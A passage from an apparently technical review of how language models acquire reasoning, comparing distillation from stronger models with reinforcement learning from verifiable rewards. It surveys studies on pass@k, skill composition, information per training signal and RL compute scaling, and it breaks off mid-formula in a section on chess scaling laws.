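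An earlier attempt to copy a strong model had mostly failed. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but more careful tests showed that the models had learned ChatGPT's style and improved little on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover well. Gudibande and colleagues recommended building better base models instead. By 2025 base models had improved, and researchers were copying long chains of reasoning rather than short answers.

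With both in place, very few examples can be enough. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 59,029 questions and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning for each. They threw out badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could already answer. From the rest they picked 1,000 examples across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and raised the model's AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%.

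A trick called budget forcing then raised the score to 56.7%. When the model tries to stop reasoning, the software blocks the stop marker and inserts the word "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work. (Out of AIME's 30 problems, the three scores correspond to 8, 15 and 17 correct answers.)

| Model with 32 billion parameters | What it learned to reason from | AIME 2024 | Teacher's score |
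|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | no added examples | 26.7% | none |
| DeepSeek-AI's reinforcement learning run | its own attempts | 47.0% | none |
| s1 | 1,000 examples from Gemini | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| s1 with budget forcing | the same 1,000 examples | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-AI's distilled model | about 800,000 samples produced with R1 | 72.6% | 79.8% |

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, report similar results from fine-tuning on 817 examples: 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH. Earlier fine-tuned models had scored 6.5% and 59.2% after training on about 100 times as much data. Their explanation, the Less-Is-More Reasoning Hypothesis, is that a few good examples can show a model how to use the relevant knowledge if it already has that knowledge from pretraining and has room to reason at length. They note that Llama 3 was trained on 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning,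 about twice the size of Llama 2's entire training set. They see reinforcement learning as a compute-intensive way to search for reasoning that developers could also write or select directly.

The errors in s1's training data fit this hypothesis well. Muennighoff and colleagues didn't remove wrong solutions, and their grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 to be correct. A model can't have learned much mathematics from so small a set with so many errors. More likely it learned to work through problems at length and check its work. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the follow-up, s1.1, used reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 instead, and Muennighoff and colleagues' grader accepted 63.0% of those solutions.

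Small sets work only when their examples are carefully chosen. Picking 1,000 examples at random, or only for length or variety, lowered s1's AIME score by about 30 percentage points on average. Ye and colleagues selected LIMO's 817 problems from a pool of tens of millions, using R1 and other strong models to find ones that were hard enough. Imitation may also be the wrong choice for smaller models. *LIMR* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on 1,389 well-chosen problems can be particularly effective for small models with limited data, compared with fine-tuning. That would make sense if small models have less knowledge for examples to draw out.

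### Can distillation create an ability?

One objection is that distillation only spreads an ability that another model already has. R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and the smaller models copied it. Byrnes accepts this. When a reader asked why companies use so much computing power for reinforcement learning if imitation conveys information with so much less, he answered that they distil whenever they can, but that distillation can't advance the state of the art. He would even classify training on another company's RLVR-produced reasoning as reinforcement learning, although it is imitation in form. By his classification, then, the DeepSeek distillations don't count in favour of imitation.

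The scores are consistent with the objection, since every student in the table scored below its teacher. DeepSeek-AI's comparison is also uneven. The distilled model benefited from reinforcement learning on R1, which has 671 billion parameters, while the other model, with 32 billion, had to develop good reasoning through its own reinforcement learning. The result shows that training a large model and copying it works better than training a small one directly, but not that imitation could have replaced reinforcement learning altogether.

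But the objection applies more to the method of reasoning than to the knowledge behind it. A thousand examples can't contain all the algebra, geometry and number theory in AIME, so the student must have learned most of that earlier, in training that was largely imitation. R1 also started from a pretrained base model. Most likely, imitation supplied the knowledge and reinforcement learning found a much better way to use it, which took much more compute to discover than to copy.

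Experts could in principle write such reasoning, so that no model would need to discover it first. There is little evidence for this. The s1 and DeepSeek examples came from models, and the small set of human-style examples at the start of R1's training made it worse at mathematics.

### Imitation first, then verification

Researchers with different sympathies agree on when imitation is useful. Wei, whose "verifier's law" naturally fits the case for verifiers, writes in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* that imitation helps get a model to succeed some of the time. He adds that developers generally avoid it after that, because a model's strengths differ from people's and it uses them best by learning from its own attempts.

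Imitation matters because it affects how often the verifier has a correct answer to reward. Suppose a training step, like R1-Zero's, uses 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving each question on a given attempt, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1.6%, so the verifier would have something to reward on only about one question every two steps. If more imitation raised the success rate to 5%, with the same verifier and algorithm, the chance would be 56%, and about 18 of the 32 questions would produce a success at each step.

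Two days after Byrnes's post, Millidge offered a fuller version of this account in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which he labels speculative. In his account, pretraining teaches language and general knowledge, but ordinary web text contains few examples of an agent carrying out a long task. Mid-training supplies them, which raises the success rate enough for reinforcement learning to start and brings the model closer to the behaviour developers want. Reinforcement learning can then move the model only a short distance, but in a very precise direction. Millidge adds that in a large model, a small change in the parameters can produce a large change in behaviour. If so, Byrnes and his critics can both be right about the size of RLVR's contribution, because he was measuring the change to the model and they were describing its effects on behaviour.

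Millidge's account also explains why language models have mostly avoided the difficulty of finding any successful behaviour to begin with, which held back earlier reinforcement learning. Pretraining gives them a huge stock of human strategies to try, and when the right one is missing, developers can add data that demonstrates it, provided someone has such data.

Byrnes notes that models seem to do best where they have both human examples and automatic checks, as in debugging software. He considers it an open question whether verifiable rewards would be enough on their own in a field far from anything people have thought about. Many people expect they would be, but he doesn't recall seeing this demonstrated with a language model.

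## Does training on verified rewards create new abilities?

Byrnes left open whether verifiable rewards alone could take a model into fields that no human text covers. Researchers have mostly tested a narrower version of this question, whether a model trained with RLVR can solve anything its base model could not. In April 2025 Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods don't achieve this. Most later work supports, disputes or reinterprets their result.

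### Base models with a thousand attempts

If RLVR teaches new ways to reason, the trained model should solve some problems that the base model never solves, however many attempts it gets. Yue and colleagues compared the two on pass@k at large values of k. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, along with versions that other researchers had trained using GRPO and a reward only for correct answers. They added two stronger models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. Each model had up to 128 attempts per problem on most of the six benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 competitions.

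They also tested two code models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model that solves problems with diagrams. In all three fields, the trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The two stronger trained models initially led by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024, but that lead disappeared with enough attempts.

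The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On one range of LiveCodeBench programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this check covered just two problems.

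In a separate experiment on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, longer training made Qwen2.5-7B more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it solved. Its pass@1 on unseen problems rose from 10.2% to 25.1% after 150 steps and 28.3% after 450, while its pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3% and then to 63.9%.

The summary makes the pattern look slightly more uniform than it is. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and three of them matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on these problems. On MATH500, all six slightly exceeded it. The evidence that RLVR adds little breadth is stronger than the evidence that it always reduces breadth.

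They attribute this to pretraining, which makes successful attempts possible but also confines the search. Attempts far from the base model's usual output usually turn into nonsense and fail, so the updates mainly reinforce what the model already tends to write. They suggest that better exploration, or repeated interaction with an environment, might remove the limit.

### Lucky answers and correct reasoning

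AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Success at high values of k may therefore reflect luck.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this. They removed AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning, leaving 18 of the 30, and found a similar crossover. They also read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems. The base model had solved seven of these. One case was unclear, and five of the other six had at least one properly reasoned solution, compared with four of six for the trained model.

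In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) thought luck mattered much more. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. There were too many solutions for people to read, so an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a version of R1 judged each one several times.

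They applied both measures to Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR-trained version. Ordinary pass@K showed the familiar crossover. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training cutoff. The benefit was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and there was none on Minerva.

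Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that checking only answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use correct reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, and the rest use flawed reasoning, which gives it 10% of the time. The mean reward is then 0.26 and the standard deviation 0.44. In a large group, GRPO gives the attempts with correct reasoning an average advantage of (0.90 − 0.26) / 0.44, or about +1.5, and the flawed ones about −0.4. Training therefore makes correct reasoning more common.

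The proof doesn't settle the dispute, because it assumes the model already reasons soundly some of the time. It also holds only on average, and an attempt with flawed reasoning still earns the full reward if its answer is correct. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those answers still rested on faulty reasoning.

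The objection weakens the evidence from AIME. It applies much less to code, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and Yue and colleagues found the same crossover there. CoT-Pass@K treats incomplete reasoning as wrong, so part of the gap may come from how fully each model writes out its steps.

### Problems gained and lost

An average score can stay the same while the set of solved problems changes. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore recorded for each question whether the starting model, the RLVR-trained model, both or neither ever solved it. They allowed 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics and between 1,024 and 16,384 on most other tasks, which included logic puzzles, science and code.

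Their main example was ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project. Its developers suspected that earlier experiments had been too short and too focused on mathematics for real exploration to begin. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, using a KL penalty to slow its drift from a reference copy that they reset from time to time. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL paper reported new reasoning patterns but acknowledged some loss on pass@K. Four of its eight authors later co-wrote *The Invisible Leash?*, which re-examines the same models.

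| Model after RLVR | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1, 1.5 billion | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL v2, 1.5 billion | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

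Losses outnumber gains in every row. Some of the gains and losses are noise. If a model solves a question once in n attempts on average, it will solve it at least once in only about 63% of runs of n attempts, so even two runs of the same model would appear to gain and lose questions. Chance could easily explain 16 gains against 23 losses, but not 48 against 175.

ProRL's gains are also real, though 39 of the second version's 48 are outside mathematics. The first version kept its lead over the starting model on three kinds of puzzle, including one form of graph colouring, up to the largest number of attempts tested. More often, the starting model caught up. On a harder graph-colouring task, ProRL answered 96% of questions correctly in one attempt and the starting model 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both reached 100%. On a task about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting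 model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model led by 40% to 30%.

ProRL started from a model distilled from R1, which had been trained with reinforcement learning. ProRL's results in the table therefore show what further reinforcement learning added to that distilled model, not what RLVR adds to a model that has only been pretrained.

Wu and colleagues came closer to answering that second question by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset with SFT and, separately, with DAPO. On Minerva, SFT gained 28 questions and lost 18, while DAPO gained 12 and lost 34. DAPO still scored higher on a single attempt, 40.8% to 36.0%. Under SFT, the model had written solutions to copy, so it received more information from the same dataset. The comparison therefore doesn't show that RLVR made poor use of the information available to it.

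### Drawing the same reasoning from a base model

If the base model already contains the reasoning, it might be possible to get it out without training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried this without a verifier. They sampled from the "power distribution", which raises the base model's probability for each complete answer to some power and rescales the results to sum to 1. With a power of 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

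Lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model's output less random, does something similar one token at a time. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains why the two methods differ. Suppose, for example, that the first word of an answer is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A leads to six equally likely endings, each with a total probability of 0.1, and B leads to only one, with a total probability of 0.4.

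- **Low temperature** compares 0.6⁴ with 0.4⁴ and picks A 84% of the time.
- **The power distribution** compares six answers worth 0.1⁴ each with one worth 0.4⁴, and picks B 98% of the time.

This distribution favours openings that lead to a few likely continuations. Nobody can calculate it exactly for long texts, so Karan and Du approximated it by repeatedly rewriting parts of a draft and tending to keep the versions to which the base model gave a higher probability. They report that single answers produced this way were as good as those from a leading reinforcement learning method, and sometimes better.

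*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reached a related conclusion by changing the base model's internal activity. The paper identified patterns of activity associated with particular reasoning behaviours and added them to the base model as it generated text, using a trained reasoning model to determine when. In one comparison, the combination recovered roughly 76% of the performance. Results differed sharply between reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning and those distilled from another model, so findings about one kind may not apply to the other.

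The newest test, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026), gives the idea only partial support. Training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. On the easier MATH-500, power sampling improved the base model's results by 2 points, compared with 13 points from GRPO. On AIME, power sampling did no better than taking the most likely token at every step. It also left 22% of attempts without a final answer, up from 12% with ordinary sampling, so a method better suited to long answers might do better.

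Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write, using the trained model's token only where the two disagreed about the most likely next token. About 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, and accuracy rose to 18.4%, an increase equal to 90.5% of the gain from RLVR. Much of the increase came from the first word. The trained model typically began with "Alright", and making the base model do the same was enough alone to raise its accuracy to 13.2%.

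This fits the view that RLVR leaves most of the base model's competence unchanged. But 4% of a 6,200-token answer is about 250 tokens, and the base model didn't choose them unaided. When the base model used its own first choice at the points of disagreement, after the same opening, accuracy reached only 14.7%. The mixture also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed may therefore be a side effect of current training methods rather than a necessary result of better accuracy.

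Evidence from inside the models is harder to interpret. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) traced which attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, matter for solving AIME problems. SFT added many heads that stayed important, while GRPO changed a few and kept revising them, which they interpret as a sign that GRPO mostly reuses existing mechanisms. But when they switched off the heads that had appeared in a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, its AIME 2024 score rose from 40.0% to 53.3%, so a head's appearance after training is evidently a poor guide to what the model has learned.

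### A task with 20 steps

Some of the disagreement over whether RLVR creates new abilities would remain even if everyone accepted the same measurements. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps in a row, and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the task with probability 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If RLVR raises the success rate to 95% per step, the probability becomes 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

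We can reasonably call this a new ability, because a base model making a million attempts per second would need about three million years to expect one success. We can also reasonably say that the model could already take every step and has become more reliable. Both descriptions fit the numbers, but they differ on whether "ability" refers to the individual steps or the whole task.

Whether training seems to have created a new ability depends partly on the length of the task. If a base model has a 10% chance of getting each step right, it would solve a three-step problem about once in 1,000 attempts, and 1,024 attempts would give it a 64% chance of at least one success. The ability would then seem to have existed before training. On a 20-step problem, 1,024 attempts would give it a chance of about 10⁻¹⁷. The same improvement per step therefore produces a crossover on short problems but not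 on long ones. Base models' success on competition mathematics is weak evidence about tasks with many more steps that could go wrong.

RLVR couldn't produce this improvement by training the model on the full task, because no attempt would pass the verifier. It would have to start with shorter tasks, on which the model sometimes succeeds.

An experimenter could separate the two views by measuring success on each step as well as on the whole task. If RLVR only improves the steps, the success rate on the whole task should be close to the product of the step rates both before and after training. It would be evidence that RLVR does more than improve the steps if a model performed every step well but failed at the combination far more often than the product predicts, and training then removed the discrepancy.

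### Practising single steps

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran much of the reliability half of this experiment. They invented notations for four algebraic systems to reduce the chance that models had seen the problems before. One system resembles the rotors of an Enigma machine. Its letters stand for the numbers 0 to 25 and add position by position, wrapping around after Z, so A,C,Z combined with B,B,C gives B,D,B.

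Researchers trained six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, on 12,800 problems that each needed a single operation. They then tested the models on 800 problems that needed two to five operations. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable, meaning that the model's success rate reached at least 12.5%. The average success rate on these newly solvable problems was about 60%. Success rates on whole problems also correlated with the product of the success rates on the individual steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

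Wang and colleagues describe these as new capabilities and illustrate the mechanism with a five-step problem. A model with a 30% chance of getting each step right solves the problem 0.24% of the time and will probably fail all 128 attempts. At 70% per step, it succeeds 17% of the time. But given 1,024 attempts, the 30% model would have a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once. By the standard of Yue and colleagues, it had the ability from the beginning. Failing 128 times shows only that the success rate is probably below about 2.3%, a limit far above 10⁻²⁰.

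The results therefore support the arithmetic of the 20-step example, but they don't settle whether to call the improvement a new ability. Training also caused some losses, as in *The Invisible Leash?*. Llama and Gemma models became worse at some single operations they had previously mastered, while the Qwen models largely avoided this.

### Learning to combine steps

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, looked for improvement beyond doing individual steps better. They defined a skill as the ability to work out the output of an invented string function from its input. If f reversed a string and g doubled its first letter, applying f and then g to "cat" would give "ttac". Because the functions are invented, the model can't have memorized the answers in pretraining.

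The model learned the individual functions before reinforcement learning began. RLVR then enabled it to handle combinations it had not seen, including ones with more functions than it had practised combining. Because the model already knew the functions, this is better evidence of a new skill than improvement on the individual functions would be. Yuan and colleagues conclude that developers should build basic skills into the base model and use reinforcement learning to develop more advanced ones.

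But *Select and Improve* (2026) found a case where RLVR did not teach a model to combine skills. The problems were chains of small calculations in a finite field, where each result feeds into the next. A model that had seen two-part chains during fine-tuning improved substantially when trained with RLVR on chains of three to five parts. A model that knew the individual calculations but had seen no chains did not improve. The paper acknowledges the tension with Yuan and colleagues and concludes that RLVR can extend the ability to combine but, in this setting, could not create it. One possible reason is that the second model almost never completed a three-part chain, so the verifier had almost nothing to reward.

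Other experiments have also produced conflicting results. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills after RLVR, but in almost all cases failed when a problem required both. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Qwen3-4B-Instruct practised writing programs that simulate moving objects, with one complication at a time, such as gravity or a rotating box. Its success rate jumped after about 200 training steps. On pairs of complications it had never practised together, its share of fully correct programs rose from almost zero to 60–70%.

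*RL Grokking Recipe* attributes the difference to the kind of combination involved. Combining simulations mostly means joining pieces of code, whereas the problems in *OMEGA* may require a new line of reasoning. This explanation seems plausible and would also fit *Select and Improve*, since a base model's training data contains a lot of code that joins parts together and presumably few chains of calculations in finite fields.

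In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) show that the structure of a solution affects how readily a model learns it, even within one task. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. RLVR-trained models learned to use more numbers than in training and to build expressions with unfamiliar shapes. They learned expressions that divide the work evenly before ones that nest one calculation inside another, and they continued to struggle with nesting on the right-hand side. If the models had only become more accurate at arithmetic, the arrangement of operations shouldn't matter so much when their number stays the same.

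Developers can also train on combinations directly. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems, joined so that the answer to one became part of the next, then tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary RLVR on single problems. With 30 billion parameters, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

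These results all concern combinations of skills the model already has. On tests that required a different kind of solution, success rates stayed near zero in *RL Grokking Recipe* and in most of the settings *OMEGA* tried. The evidence is therefore fairly good that RLVR can create new abilities by combining existing skills, provided the model sometimes combines them correctly before training. There is little evidence yet that RLVR teaches a model a step it never took before.

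### Small models and short training

Most of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and nearly all have between 1 and 32 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1. Even Zhang and colleagues, who published their experiments in October 2026, used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The training was also short. Wang and colleagues ran 100 steps and Zhang and colleagues used a version of their main model from step 460, whereas R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps.

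This could bias the results in either direction. A larger base model has more skills for RLVR to combine and succeeds at harder tasks often enough to learn from them. But it also solves more problems before RLVR, which leaves fewer that could reveal a new ability. In the counts by Wu and colleagues, the 14-billion-parameter models lost far fewer questions than the 1.5-billion-parameter ones, but also gained fewer. The larger and smaller models also had different developers and training recipes.

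Outsiders can't easily repeat these tests on the leading models of 2026, because they would need the model from before reinforcement learning as well as the finished one, and companies seldom release both. A developer with both models would still need a better measure than pass@k. On tasks with hundreds of steps, the base model would almost certainly fail every attempt, so the trained model would seem to have a new ability. This would happen whether RLVR had taught the model to combine steps or had only made each step more reliable. The developer could distinguish between these explanations by measuring each model's success on the individual steps.

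## How much each method teaches for the compute it uses

RLVR makes models much better at the tasks they are trained on, but it seems to waste compute. A model may write a million tokens on one problem and then receive only a pass or fail. In 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, and Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, each tried to estimate how much less information this provides than imitation does.

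### The information in a verdict

Information theory measures a message by how much uncertainty it removes. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the verdict on one attempt carries, on average, at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

A verdict provides at most 1 bit of information on average. This maximum occurs when the probability of success, p, is 0.5, because the verdict is then hardest to predict. At p = 0.01, a success provides 6.6 bits but happens on average once in 100 attempts, and each failure provides only 0.0145 bits, so the average is 0.08 bits per attempt.

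Patel compares this with imitation, which shows the model the right answer. The answer provides −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the model would have found it itself, so imitation teaches more when p is lower.

| Chance of the right answer | Bits from a verdict | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 16.6 |

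The last row shows an untrained model guessing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000. Patel's example is the unfinished sentence "The sky is". In imitation, the model sees that the next word is "blue". In reinforcement learning, it might guess "halcyon", learn that this is wrong, and guess again. It would need about 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of guessing the right token at least once.

Patel adds that a model spends most of its training in the lower rows. He assumes that each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of compute, so verdicts become informative only in the last part of training. This assumption is shaky, because scaling laws for pretraining describe prediction error, not success rates, and going from 90% to 99% reliability can also take a lot of compute. But his main point doesn't depend on it. A model that nearly always fails learns almost nothing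 from a verifier, as with the groups of attempts that GRPO can't learn from.

This also helps explain why self-play worked so well in Go. An equally strong opponent keeps the probability of winning, p, close to 0.5, so each result carries nearly a full bit of information. AlphaGo Zero got even more information from learning to copy its own search, which ordinary RLVR doesn't do.

### Ord's estimate

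Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) focuses more on the length of the attempts. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so that is the most a model could learn from a token of pretraining text. Because much of the text soon becomes predictable, Ord estimates that the model learns about 3 bits per token for most of training.

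For reinforcement learning, he assumes attempts of at least 10,000 tokens, since DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 on a typical AIME problem. One bit at the end of 10,000 tokens is 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guesses a million tokens per attempt, which gives a millionth of a bit per token. He concludes that the move to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

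The published figures for R1-Zero allow a rough check of Ord's range. Its 5.3 million attempts could have yielded at most 5.3 million bits from the verdicts on its answers, or less than a megabyte. At 3 bits per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining come to about 44 trillion bits, or 5.5 terabytes. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the pretraining compute. Pretraining therefore offered roughly 300,000 times as much information per unit of compute, which is well within Ord's range.

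Ord notes that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a model may learn far less than either. Partial credit could raise the limit for reinforcement learning, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Information also differs in value, since whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment hardly ever does.

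He still thinks the gap is real. He assumes GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters and was trained on about ten trillion tokens of text. If it had learned only one bit per million tokens, it would hold ten million bits, or one for every 100,000 parameters, which is hard to believe of a model that knows so much. His best guess is that because reinforcement learning provides so little information, it produces deep skill in the tasks it covers but fewer unplanned gains elsewhere.

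### Why a few bits can be enough

Training on less than a megabyte of verifier verdicts made R1-Zero's AIME accuracy five times as high, so a model's ability is not proportional to the amount of information it receives in training.

One explanation is that the base model already contains most of what it needs, and choosing among things it can already do takes very little information. If a model has 1,000 ways to approach a type of problem and one of them works, about 10 bits are enough to identify it. In an extreme case, Zhang and colleagues found that a base model improved just from starting its answers with "Alright", a fixed first word that amounts to only a few bits of instruction.

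In a July 2026 reply to Ord and Patel, Millidge writes that he at first agreed with them and was puzzled that reinforcement learning kept working. He notes that it can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps, whereas ten steps of pretraining achieve practically nothing. He attributes the difference to how much of the information from each method is relevant to the task. A verdict on an attempt carries at most one bit, but that bit is entirely about the task. In pretraining, the model learns to predict every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether a task succeeds, so only a small part of each update is useful.

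He compares this to late pretraining, when developers lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The random part of the updates then matters less, and the model's predictions suddenly improve. He says reinforcement learning has a similar effect, but makes the model more precise on a narrow set of tasks instead of on text in general.

Millidge also points out that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well in practice than reinforcement learning. Counting bits per token would predict the opposite by a wide margin, because fine-tuning provides a training signal at every token. This is limited evidence, since the model wrote those tokens itself and they contain no new information about the world. The only new information is which attempts passed, and reinforcement learning uses that too. The comparison does show that the number of training signals is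 a bad measure of information, but it does not change Ord's ceiling.

Millidge accepts the ceiling and thinks reinforcement learning could never teach a language from scratch. He, Ord and Patel therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, since all three expect RLVR to depend on a strong base model. They differ over how much a few well-targeted bits can improve that model, which arithmetic can't settle.

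### How performance grows with more reinforcement learning

The other approach is to measure how performance changes as compute increases. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) does this using charts OpenAI published for its reasoning models. On the o1 chart, 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised accuracy on AIME from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much. A chart for o3 shows a similar trend, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

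Letting a model write longer answers produced the same gain with a smaller increase in compute. In the preprint version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that using 100 times as much compute when the model answers typically matches using 10,000 times as much in training. He thinks reinforcement learning helps mostly by enabling models to use long chains of thought well, and that it also improves performance at a fixed length, but not enough to drive progress. The gains from training and from longer answers are hard to separate, though, because a model that hasn't learned to use a long answer gains little from being allowed one.

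Khatri and colleagues ran the experiments themselves, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps they measured its average accuracy on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each. They found that accuracy R after an amount of compute C follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

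Here R₀ is the starting accuracy and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Their longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. They estimated a ceiling of 0.645 and a B of 1.70 from the first half, and the second half followed the predicted curve closely. With B at 1.70, the model makes about 2% of its gain by a tenth of C_mid and 98% by ten times C_mid, so nearly all the improvement happens within a hundredfold range of compute. A power law, the usual curve for pretraining, fitted this run badly. From the same data, it predicted that accuracy would eventually reach 100%.

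The ceiling on performance from reinforcement learning depends on the model, dataset and training recipe. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one recipe just by computing the model's last layer with greater numerical precision. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it, although both slowed progress at first. Methods that looked better in short runs sometimes ended up worse. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

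Their curve is also far steeper than Ord's. When B is 1.70, going from 20% to 80% of the eventual gain takes only about five times as much compute, compared with 10,000 times for Ord's curve. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since 80% of the eventual gain in this run is well short of 80% accuracy. Another possible reason for the difference is that Khatri and colleagues tested on problems much like those in training. OpenAI presumably trained on a wide mixture of tasks, and if each kind of task has its own steep curve, starting at a different amount of compute, the average would climb slowly. Both results are compatible with rapid gains on a chosen task and slow gains overall, but OpenAI's charts can't show whether that happened.

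### Dividing a budget between the two

A company can divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning without knowing how many bits each method supplies. It should move compute from one to the other until the last GPU-hour used on each produces the same improvement. If companies do this reasonably well, an extra GPU-hour yields about the same gain from either method, even when a company devotes far more compute to pretraining. This argument assumes sensible budgeting, and companies can misjudge returns that they are still learning to measure.

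Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured the trade-off directly, using chess because the models could be small and a program could check every move. They copied the usual stages of training:

- **Pretraining:** models learned to predict the moves in human games from the website Lichess.
- **SFT:** the models learned to write out several possible continuations of a game and then commit to one.
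- **Reinforcement learning:** GRPO trained the models on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right.

They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters and used 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning to fit a joint scaling law. Let N be the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, L the model's prediction error after pretraining, and C the compute for reinforcement learning. The share of fairly hard puzzles that the model solves at the first attempt is then

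R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20).

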